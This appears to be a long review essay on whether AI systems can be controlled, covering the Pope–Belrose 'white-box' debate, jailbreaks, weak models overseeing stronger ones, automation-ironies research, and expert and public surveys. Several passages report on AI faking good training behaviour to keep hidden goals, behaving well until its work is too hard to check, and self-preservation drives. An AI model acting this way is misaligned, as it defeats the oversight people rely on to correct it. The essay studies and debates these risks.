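Suppose a network has a single weight, currently 1, and its error is (weight − 3)². The error's slope at that weight is −4, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4, and the error falls from 4 to 2.56. Someone who could not see inside the network would have to try changes and watch the results, roughly as a parent does with a child. With a billion weights, testing each one separately would take about a billion trials for one step, whereas gradient descent finds all the slopes in one calculation.

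Soares objected that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them. Pope answered that Soares had missed the point, because the white-box claim is about control and has almost nothing to do with understanding. The claim is that optimising with access to the weights controls a system better than optimising without it, even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works.

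Byrnes wanted everyone to stop using both terms. He listed two facts that he hoped all sides could accept. The first is that it might take decades to give a satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably says "apple" and not "banana", while the designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left could explain the problem fairly soon. The second is that a developer can inspect and adjust a model's billions of weights, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. Byrnes thought neither fact alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

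Pope is right that people can steer something they do not understand. Samuel could improve his checkers program without knowing which weights it would settle on. But gradient descent reduces only the error that someone has chosen to measure. Belrose and Pope argued that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would turn the parts of the network behind the plot into something that improved performance. Samin replied that an AI with quite different goals might understand that it has to score well during training. It would then score well, and nothing in the training procedure would push its goals to change.

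Pope argued against this possibility in his earlier essay. A network passes information through a series of layers. A computation that needs only half the layers can sit at many different depths, while one that needs them all can be arranged in only one way, so he thought training would tend to find short computations. That would make training less likely to produce an AI that first holds some unrelated goal and then works out that it should please its trainers. He said the evidence available in 2023 was consistent with this tendency, which is a fairly weak claim.

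They also disagreed about values. Soares said that an AI would obviously be able to work out what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. Pope replied that he and Belrose thought human values were easy both to learn and to connect to decisions, so an AI would become aligned before it could destroy civilisation.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it not to do. Pope counted jailbreaks as a form of control, though many people take them as evidence that AIs are hard to control. In his view, the user has controlled the model, and the developer will then try to take control back. Pope wrote that concluding that AIs are uncontrollable is like watching table tennis and deciding that the balls have an intrinsic tendency to reverse direction.

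In the discussion below Byrnes's reply, Sam Marks said that a successful jailbreak still shows that the developer failed to align the model as intended. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* adds that jailbroken models seem to know the rule and break it anyway, and takes this as evidence that alignment is not easy.

Pope is right that a jailbroken model is obeying someone, but that doesn't make the model easy to control. No employer would call a very obedient clerk easy to control if the clerk handed the accounts to any stranger with a clever story.

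### Whether control carries over to stronger systems

Belrose and Pope thought each generation of controllable AIs could help to control the next, and that this could continue up to very high levels of capability. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Byrnes's reply, accepted the argument if each generation can ensure the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense. He thought it might fail if people had only enough safeguards to get useful work from an AI while preventing catastrophe. AIs smarter than people could then behave well until they were doing work too hard for people to check.

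Samin also doubted that systems weaker than people could supervise stronger ones. He had already expected weak systems to be able to oversee one another, so their success did little to change his mind. Soares compared the problem to Newtonian mechanics, which passed many tests but failed at high energies. Scientists can normally learn from such a failure and try again, but he feared that the first failure with a superintelligent system would leave no chance to do so. Pope, replying to a reader of his earlier essay, called the reasons for expecting alignment methods to fail on more capable models "extremely weak". He expected even simple methods to work on superhuman systems.

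Soares also drew an analogy with evolution. If squirrels bred to reproduce had not invented birth control, that would not show that cleverer squirrels would never invent it. Pope replied that evolution and machine learning work so differently that nobody should use one to predict the other. This may well be right, but rejecting the analogy does not provide evidence about future systems.

Byrnes argued more narrowly that Belrose and Pope had used the properties of language models to make predictions about future AIs that might work more like brains. He asked them to disavow the essay if developers trained powerful AI in a meaningfully different way. Belrose "flatly" denied that the argument depended on language models. She thought it held in a wide range of cases, as long as developers aligned the AI with some kind of white-box optimisation.

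### Competition

Byrnes also argued that catastrophe would be likely even if control had an easy technical solution. Someone could still build an AI that relentlessly pursues a particular result, such as military victory or profit, because that looks like the best way to get it. Others might trust a safeguard that does not work, or release such a system just to see what happens. Carefully supervised AIs would then exist alongside uncontrolled ones, and people's safety would depend on regulation and on whether defence is easier than attack. He leaned towards pessimism and thought that reasonable people could disagree, but not that they could put the risk as low as 1%.

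Byrnes grants Belrose and Pope their technical claim here but still estimates a far higher risk than they do. Belrose's reply dealt with his technical points. Pope comes closer to this argument in his first essay, where he also assumes that AI works as its builders intend and worries about the builders. But Pope worries that too few people will have control, while Byrnes worries that too many people will give it up.

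### Views in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Pope pointed out that OpenAI had aligned each successive assistant model more robustly than the last, and he saw no strong reason for the trend to reverse suddenly. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, partly supports this in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). His impression is that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with their developers' specifications. But he thinks alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability, and he counts robustness against deliberate attacks among the unsolved problems. If Barak is right, AI can become more dangerous even as it becomes more controllable.

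Using one AI to control the next has become a research programme. Transformer describes proposals in which weaker but aligned models monitor stronger ones. These proposals show that researchers take Belrose and Pope's idea seriously, but they do not answer Greenblatt's question about what happens when an AI's work becomes too hard to check.

Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, returned to the question in late 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He uses a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial, through building a steam engine, to the Apollo programme and beyond. He puts alignment at the easy end, and does not expect people to fail, if researchers can detect and evaluate the problems that remain. But he thinks an Apollo-sized problem is still very possible, because there has been little evidence to rule it out. His optimistic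 case therefore depends on developers being able to notice what is wrong with a model, which white-box access, as Pope defined it, does not guarantee.

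## Why engineers treated the human operator as the unreliable part

Engineers who design cockpits, chemical plants and control rooms have to decide which jobs to give to people and which to machines. Few of them have argued about control in print, as Samuel and Pope did, but their decisions depend on assumptions about whether people or machines are more likely to fail.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on the future of air traffic control. It contained a list of 11 things that either people or machines did better at the time. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint it in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. In paraphrase, it runs:

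| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
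| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Designers could break a job into functions, use such a list to judge whether a person or a machine would do each one better, and automate the functions that suited a machine. In a broker's office, a program would calculate prices and send routine orders, and a clerk would deal with orders that made no sense. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review which found that practitioners still used Fitts's list and its variants more than any other technique.

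The method treats the person as one component among others. A US Air Force report based on a chapter by Fitts describes "man as a link in a control system" and examines at which links human error enters. A person keeps a function only until somebody works out how to mechanise it. The psychologist James Reason called this a paradox: engineers should give a machine any task they can describe exactly, but for the rest they have to rely on human flexibility that nobody can define. Fitts had already accepted the point in 1962, when he wrote that people's inability to build a machine to match a person at some function only showed their ignorance of psychology. In the same article he called his own effort at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

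The list is weak evidence that designers thought machines were easier to control than people. Only one of its 11 entries, the machine's fast response to control signals, has much to do with ease of control. The rest compare how well people and machines perform, and a designer could agree with all of them while worrying that nobody could stop the machine in time.

Fitts and his co-authors advised "great caution" about assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down. They also warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in flying by hand. They observed that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively. Learning automation now does a version of this, so a designer who applied the 1951 method today would reassign several functions from people to machines. The warning about monitoring would then matter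 more, because people would have more to monitor and less to do themselves.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, wrote that a designer may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate him from the system. But designers also make mistakes, which remain in the system after the operator is removed, and Bainbridge thought these could be a major source of operating problems. She gave no figures, explaining that people who had collected data were reluctant to publish them because the numbers were hard to interpret.

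Designers also cannot automate everything, so the operator gets the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, with little to support the person doing them. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and call for help or take over if it goes wrong.

Operators who have only been monitoring a process are badly prepared to take it over. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and made it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner, and then struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy corrections. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because something is usually wrong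 by then.

The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly lacks this preparation and so takes longer to understand a fault. Bainbridge feared that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have them.

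Even a skilled person can effectively monitor a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats Bainbridge's point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control may also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller may open a valve a little further each hour. The temperature stays steady until the valve is fully open, and then it rises because the controller can no longer compensate.

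Bainbridge thought operators sometimes had an impossible task. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. He cannot follow them as fast as the computer makes them, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable. With a learning system, he may have no written rule to compare the decisions with.

For faults that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted reliable automatic protection at any price. If engineers could not provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. For slower faults, she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator, although nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Where a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should use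 methods and a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

Bainbridge also considered how operators feel about control. At one automated plant, operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. She connected this with the importance of skill, since skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. But people do not necessarily have to control the process themselves to benefit. She cited a preliminary study that linked highly controllable processes with low stress and good health, whether control was manual or came from adequate automatic equipment.

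Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a five-page paper that relies on other people's experiments and on examples from industry. It makes a good case that automation can weaken the people who are supposed to supervise it. Almost 30 years later, in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to look for surviving examples. But Bainbridge's paper is weak evidence of what designers believed. She did not survey any designers, and wrote only that their view of the operator "may be" that he is unreliable.

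### Why organisations blame operators

In *The Organizational Context of Human Factors* (1982), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that engineers respond to what top managers reward. His explanation, which he developed in a journal article the following year, does not assume that engineers had a low opinion of operators. Managers favour designs that are new, compact and cheap to build, while operators need familiar equipment that they can reach, read and maintain. An engineer will probably never learn what a bad design does to the people who use it. The operators know, but everyone else regards their complaints as self-serving.

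One of Perrow's examples is a steam propulsion system that the US Navy installed in about 100 ships. The Navy did not involve human factors specialists in the design. Some valves were mislabelled, some gauges were behind hot pipes, and the crew had to coordinate between decks largely by loudspeaker while wearing ear protection. The system had 37 serious boiler explosions in five years.

After failures like these, Perrow wrote, investigators readily settle on "operator error", sometimes because no equipment has broken and only the operator is left to blame. But people may also assume that a sophisticated design is inherently less likely to fail than a simple one, so any failure must be the operator's. Anyone who reasons like this can go on believing that a machine is safe however many accidents it has. Perrow thought that blaming the operator also spared people a more disturbing conclusion,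 that engineers should not build a dangerous system if they cannot make it safe.

Attributions of this kind are much older than automation. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, begins with the astronomer Maskelyne, who dismissed an assistant in 1796 because the man's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the case and found systematic reasons for the discrepancy.

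Perrow noticed that high-status operators could resist blame for accidents. Airline pilots had a union with enough money to investigate crashes attributed to "pilot error", and they had a significant say in cockpit design. Poorly paid workers in nuclear and chemical plants had neither advantage. Engineers in different places also responded differently to the same problem. When navigation and collision-avoidance aids failed to reduce accidents at sea, Americans added more automation for officers to monitor. Europeans began to design equipment for the whole bridge crew and trained junior officers to question doubtful decisions.

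A story Perrow heard at Boeing suggests that some designers distrusted some kinds of evidence more than they distrusted operators. A human factors specialist complained that the knobs on a new radio receiver were too hard to turn. The designers were not persuaded, even when a test showed that only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn one. They gave way after the specialist measured the force needed to turn the knobs in three earlier Boeing aircraft and presented the numbers formally.

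Perrow admitted that most of his account of designers was conjecture, and that he knew of no systematic evidence on the question, or even good case studies. But it is plausible, and if it is right, an engineer could think operators were competent and still design a system as if they were a nuisance. Engineering practice therefore shows what designers assumed, but not what each of them believed.

### The certainty trough

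People who use or manage a machine may be more confident in it than the people who make it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed this in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. He drew a curve of people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from its making. The makers are moderately uncertain because they know the weaknesses in their own data. People who are committed to the technology but only use or manage it are the least uncertain. Those who distrust the institutions behind it or support a rival technology are the most uncertain. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty in the middle of the curve the "certainty trough".

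MacKenzie based his idea of the certainty trough on documents and interviews with people who had worked on missiles. Engineers knew, for example, that test flights over one stretch of ocean might be a poor guide to accuracy on the different routes missiles would take in a war. Some outsiders had political reasons to raise similar doubts. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, made the missiles' supposed accuracy a campaign issue, according to a reading group's blog post on MacKenzie's work, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007).

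MacKenzie (1998) extended the idea to other technologies in *The Certainty Trough* and wrote that several pieces of research suggested the pattern. He presented the curve as schematic, and it does not plot the three groups' measured confidence.

Myanna Lahsen found a different pattern when she observed and interviewed climate modellers, who were sometimes worse than users at seeing the faults in their own models. She also had trouble separating makers from users, because many sites contribute to one model. The same difficulty would arise with AI, where one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells the result.

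Nobody appears to have tested the trough directly on AI. A test would have to ask the same questions of the people who build a system, the managers and customers committed to it, and outsiders. Surveys that compare AI researchers with the public leave out the middle group, which matters most to the hypothesis. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of AI in national security, describes how people lose their early expectations of a technology when they see how it performs, then become overconfident again once it matures. MacKenzie's hypothesis is about a person's distance from the making of a technology, not the technology's age. The study does suggest how someone in the trough might think, since it describes confidence in AI as coming from faith in the coders, testers and evaluators rather than from knowing how the algorithms work.

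An engineer can be modest about a particular machine and still be certain about machines in general. Samuel was very sure that machines would stay under control, but he was frank about how badly the checkers program he built could play. He is therefore not a counterexample to MacKenzie's evidence about missile accuracy, which concerns engineers' modesty about particular machines.

### The driver as the "critical reason" in 94% of crashes

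In 2015 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a statistical note on the causes of crashes, based on a sample of 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 that was weighted to represent about 2.2 million. Investigators had gone to the scenes and recorded one "critical reason" for each crash. This was the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, and it is often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and could not determine it in the other 2%.

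The note warned against interpreting the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. NHTSA nevertheless told the public, on its own web page about automated vehicles, that human error was to blame for 94% of serious crashes, and based the vehicles' potential to save lives on this figure. The caution was lost as the figure passed from the analysts who produced it to people promoting a technology. MacKenzie would have expected this, although one example does not establish a pattern.

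Recording only one reason for each crash hides the other causes. Suppose a driver on worn tyres comes over a hill too fast, sees a badly marked junction late, and hits a turning car. An investigator may record that the driver failed to look properly. But better tyres, a lower speed limit or a clearer sign might each have prevented the crash, so better roads could prevent more than the 2% of crashes attributed to the environment.

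The figure also says nothing about how well a replacement would drive. If software takes over, it can misjudge another car's speed just as a person can, and it may fail in ways that people do not. What matters is the net effect:

crashes with automation = crashes now − crashes prevented + crashes added

If automation prevented 34 crashes in every 100 and added 10 (an invented number), there would be 76. The 94% figure does not give the number prevented or the number added.

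In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, estimated how many crashes self-driving cars would prevent. Its researchers Alexandra Mueller, Jessica Cicchino and David Zuby classified the driver errors in more than 5,000 crashes from the same NHTSA survey. They imagined that every vehicle was self-driving and asked which errors would disappear simply because machines perceive better than people and do not get drunk or fall asleep. Sensing and perception errors alone accounted for 24% of the crashes, and incapacitated drivers for another 10%. By this estimate, self-driving cars would prevent about a third of the crashes, even if their sensors always worked.

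The other two-thirds mostly involved errors of prediction, decision or execution, such as misjudging a gap in traffic, driving too fast for the conditions or steering too sharply to avoid a hazard. The IIHS researchers argued that automation would prevent these only if designers made the vehicles put safety ahead of the passenger's wish to arrive sooner. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes self-driving car companies, objected that self-driving vehicles would obey speed limits and traffic laws, and calculated from the same study that they could avoid about 72% of crashes. The difference between a third and 72% depends mainly on how designers make the vehicles drive. Neither figure subtracts the new crashes that automation might cause.

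The estimate is probably a little low because the survey excluded crashes between midnight and 6 a.m. Drunk and sleepy drivers are more common then, and a machine would have an obvious advantage over them.

### Where automation reduced accidents

Engineers who wanted to take some tasks away from people had good reasons. De Winter and Dodou point out that even Nehemiah Jordan, one of the strongest critics of Fitts's list, granted that the facts in every version of it were correct. The 94% figure also partly supports the engineers, since it suggests that a car's mechanical parts are very seldom the last thing to fail before a crash. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, where they had much more to attend to.

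Automation has had clear successes on the road. Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, and brakes individual wheels when the two differ. IIHS research in 2010 estimated that it cuts the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half. In 2017 Cicchino compared cars with and without systems designed to stop them hitting the vehicle in front. Cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer of these crashes than cars without either system, and cars that also braked by themselves had 50% fewer. These are comparisons of cars in ordinary use, not randomised trials, but an engineer would expect such a difference if the driver's reaction was the slow part of the system.

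Airliners flew into the ground far less often after regulators in the 1970s began requiring equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to it. Pilots still had to act on the warning, so automation can improve safety without replacing the operator.

Stability control and automatic braking act without waiting for a person, but only briefly and for a narrow purpose. The driver does the rest of the driving and stays in practice. Nobody has to watch the equipment for hours in case it fails, a job Bainbridge thought people could not do.

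## What surveys of experts and the public show

Researchers can ask people directly what they believe about control, whereas the design of a cockpit or a chemical plant gives only indirect evidence of its engineers' beliefs. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what makes a hazard seem risky to experts and to the public, and some researchers now use similar methods to study opinions about AI.

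### The psychometric method

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists them: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it takes effect, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much control people have over it, how new it is, whether it is chronic or catastrophic, how much people dread it, and how severe its consequences are.

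The participants also judged how risky each hazard was overall. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein describe asking people to score the least risky hazard 10 and the others in proportion, so that a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky as the least risky hazard. A group of experts did this, as did three groups of lay people (students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of an organisation called the Active Club).

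The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find characteristics that rose and fell together across the 30 hazards. If the hazards that people dread are mostly the ones they expect to be fatal, for example, a single factor can replace both scales. Studies of this kind have repeatedly found a "dread" factor, an "unknown" factor and a third for the number of people exposed, although two factors were enough in *Rating the Risks*.

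Control's place among these factors varies. Slovic and his colleagues found that people typically judged voluntary risks to be well known and controllable. Other researchers have counted personal control as part of dread. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports that lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor for half of the hazards studied, so the grouping seems to depend on the hazard.

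### How control goes with judged risk

Participants rated nuclear power as uncontrollable, and the students and League members ranked it as the riskiest of the 30 hazards. But participants also rated it as dreaded, unfamiliar, catastrophic and fatal, so this case cannot show how much the lack of control contributed to its perceived risk. Slovic and his colleagues thought that people's fear of a disaster explained much or all of the difference between nuclear power's high perceived risk and the few deaths it caused in a normal year.

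Across all 30 hazards, the students' and League members' ratings of dread and lethality, together with their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted their risk scores almost perfectly. Control was not one of these predictors, so it probably adds little once the others are known. It may still affect the scores indirectly, since people may dread some hazards partly because they cannot control them. The experts' risk scores closely followed the number of deaths each year and were not related to any of the nine characteristics, including control.

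The scale also measures a different kind of control from the one Wiener and Samuel argued about. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* describes it as people's control over their exposure to a hazard, which is close to personal control. A link between low ratings on this scale and high perceived risk would therefore not show that people feel safer with a machine that obeys its maker.

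These results also compare hazards rather than people. To find out whether a belief in control goes with seeing less risk in AI, researchers have to compare people who hold the belief with people who do not.

Not all studies that apply the method to AI measure control. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* focuses on how subjective or objective a task seems and on the risk from errors. The control questions in *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs, ask whether AI makes important areas of a person's life feel uncontrollable. A worker whose shifts are set by software could answer "very much" even if the software does exactly what the employer wants. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) names familiarity, trust and privacy among the key influences on how risky AI seems, and finds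 little systematic research on how people form these perceptions.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Severin Field came closer to measuring the belief itself in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and estimated that about 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey.

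Field drew nine statements from objections to AI safety that experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table paraphrases the statements and gives the share of all respondents who agreed, followed by each group's average rating.

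| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
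| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Two of these statements closely resemble positions from the 1960 dispute. Samuel would have agreed that AIs are tools without their own goals, and Wiener's man in the street thought people could always interfere with a machine. A little over a third of Field's respondents agreed with each statement, so both ideas remain fairly common among people who know the technology well.

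Field found that respondents who agreed with either of these two statements tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. He called this group of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool". A second group, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combined the expectation that AIs will develop self-preservation drives with the view that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The arguments for these two outlooks are much the same as those Pope and his critics make.

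The beliefs also correlated with what respondents wanted. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, while those who wanted nobody ever to build it rated it 1.8.

### How much Field's survey can show

Field's clusters are groups of beliefs, and many respondents did not fit neatly into either. Since 43% said that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have said both. The correlations may also have been fairly weak. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

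Very few safety researchers took part. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh (1.29, for example, is 9 divided by 7), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If so, at least five of the seven strongly disagreed that people can always turn off AIs. Most of the safety researchers had joined a programme about the dangers of AI, and may well have done so because they already doubted that people could control it. The group's average of 1.29 is therefore weak evidence about how expertise in safety affects a person's views.

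The respondents included about 55 academics and 14 people from industry. Those from industry had slightly less faith in the off switch than the academics, but were slightly more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. If faith in the off switch were the main thing that lowers perceived risk, one would expect the opposite. However, with so few respondents, the differences could easily be due to chance.

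The low response rate could bias the results in either direction. As Field notes, experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, the true share of AI researchers who think people can always turn off AIs is probably higher than 35%.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical of AI risk because they do not know the safety literature. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AIs that are more capable than people), 15% agreed with the off-switch statement, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may have come first.

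A small experiment in the survey could have helped to settle this. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages, including a warning from the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for him to conclude that the passages had any effect. A few minutes of reading is a poor test of what years of familiarity with a subject might do, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

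Both statements are imperfect measures of what they seem to measure. The off-switch statement covers whether an AI could be corrected, but not whether anyone would notice in time that it needed correcting. A respondent might also disagree with it because they think a company would refuse to switch off a profitable system. Agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks does not show how high a respondent thinks those risks are. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% could reasonably agree after hearing other experts put it at 99%.

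A general attitude to AI could also produce Field's clusters. An enthusiast might agree with every reassuring statement on the list, whether about control, risk or timing, without inferring one from another.

### Experts and the German public

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared the views of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, with those of 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant saw 15 short statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might be or do in 10 years. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was and how positive they felt about it. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The table gives the ratings for four statements that relate to control.

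| In 10 years | Likelihood (experts) | Likelihood (public) | Risk (experts) | Risk (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | +18 | +44 | +57 |
| AI is always subordinate to us in working life | −15 | −5 | +15 | +13 |
| AI makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +57 | +34 | +50 | +53 |
| Criminals misuse AI | +91 | +68 | +78 | +68 |

The public thought it somewhat likely (+18) that humans would lose control of AI within 10 years, while the experts thought it somewhat unlikely, rating it 42 points lower. These ratings are positions on a scale, not percentage chances. Only about 25 experts would have rated each statement, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

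On average, the experts thought the 71 developments were more likely than the public did, and they were more confident that AI would make independent decisions affecting people's lives. They seem to have expected people to hand over many decisions to AI without losing control of it.

The experts thought it unlikely that AI would always be subordinate to people at work, and on average they rated this as less likely than the public did, so their answers don't show a belief that machines will be obedient. Some may have been thinking of AI in management, since they were roughly neutral about whether it would hold leadership positions. A person can lose authority to a machine at work while the company that owns the machine keeps control of it.

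Both groups considered losing control of AI a serious risk. The experts rated this risk only 13 points lower than the public did, a difference that might be due to chance because there were so few experts. The experts, who unlike the public expected people to stay in control, also saw less risk in AI overall, with an average risk rating of 19 across all 71 statements, compared with 35 for the public. This fits the belief Wiener described.

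The difference may have several other causes. The experts had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public sample, and 93 of the 119 were men. Dolan (2025) reports in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* that older members of the German public tended to see more risk in AI. The experts also saw more benefit in AI than the public did, and may have had a professional interest in thinking well of it. Neither sample separated out the managers and committed customers who would be in MacKenzie's certainty trough.

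These group averages cannot show whether the individuals who expected people to stay in control also saw less risk. Brauner and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check. Roughly 230 members of the public should have rated the statement about losing control, and each also judged the risk of 14 other developments. If those who thought a loss of control unlikely rated the other 14 as less risky, that would be better evidence of a link than a comparison between experts and the public, although it would not show which belief came first.

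The researchers also asked the German public what AI governance should focus on most. The most popular answer, chosen by 45% according to Dolan, was ensuring human control and oversight. This shows how much people want control of AI, but they could want it because they think it is being lost or because they think it is achievable.

### What Americans worry about

In October 2025, 403 people in the United States rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI in a survey for the organisation Clearer Thinking. *Study Report*, by Travis M., ranks the problems by average concern. Misinformation came first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. People handing over more and more control to AIs came seventh, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in every domain, came thirteenth. Many of the averages in the middle of the list were too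 close for their exact order to mean much, but the top three were clearly ahead of most others.

The top three can all happen with an AI that does exactly what it is told. Pope feared this kind of danger from loyal machines and their owners. A person can therefore be very concerned about AI without thinking it uncontrollable.

The item about handing over control is also ambiguous. Its short definition describes AIs controlling more and more functions of society and people having less say over decisions. A respondent might worry that the machines will stop obeying anyone, or that they will keep obeying an insurer or an advertiser and leave everyone else without influence. The first worry is about perceived controllability, and the second is mostly about personal control.

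Respondents who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48, and a single general factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. This makes it more plausible that a general attitude to AI explains some of the pattern in Field's results, although he surveyed a very different group. If worry about losing control mostly rises and falls with worry about everything else, its correlation with perceived risk is weak evidence about control in particular.

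Travis M. also found no relationship between how much respondents said they knew about AI and how concerned they were. This makes a general lack of knowledge a less likely explanation for people's views of risk. The finding is compatible with Field's, because Field measured familiarity with a few terms from the safety literature. Hardly any of the 403 respondents called themselves experts, so the survey cannot show whether experts differ.

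### The reasons people give for trusting AI

Open questions can reveal whether control occurs to people without prompting. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, described pairs of imaginary AI products to more than 450 people from over 30 countries. Participants chose which product in each pair they would trust more, and could explain why. She sorted about 3,000 of their explanations into four lines of reasoning:

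- A system cannot do as well as a human, so a human should be in charge of it.
- People should not trust what they cannot question and explain, so experts should check a system's output.
- People should be cautious about any use of AI, and use it only where little is at stake.
- Many problems are too messy for a computer, but it can be trusted with simple ones that suit calculation.

Some respondents based their preferences partly on human control. One preferred a legal assistance system because it worked mainly with direct instructions, which is close to the belief that an obedient machine is safer. More often, respondents who reasoned this way wanted a person to be present or to make the final decision, and they preferred systems that made recommendations over systems that acted for them. Many who chose a driverless bus over a driverless truck did so because they assumed the bus would still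 have a driver, although the description did not mention one.

These people saw control as coming from a human supervisor rather than from the machine itself. An operator in a control room would probably reassure them, even though Bainbridge doubted how well that operator could take over. Another respondent distrusted a personal finance program because nobody could know who was controlling it. That objection was to the program's owner and would remain even if the program worked perfectly.

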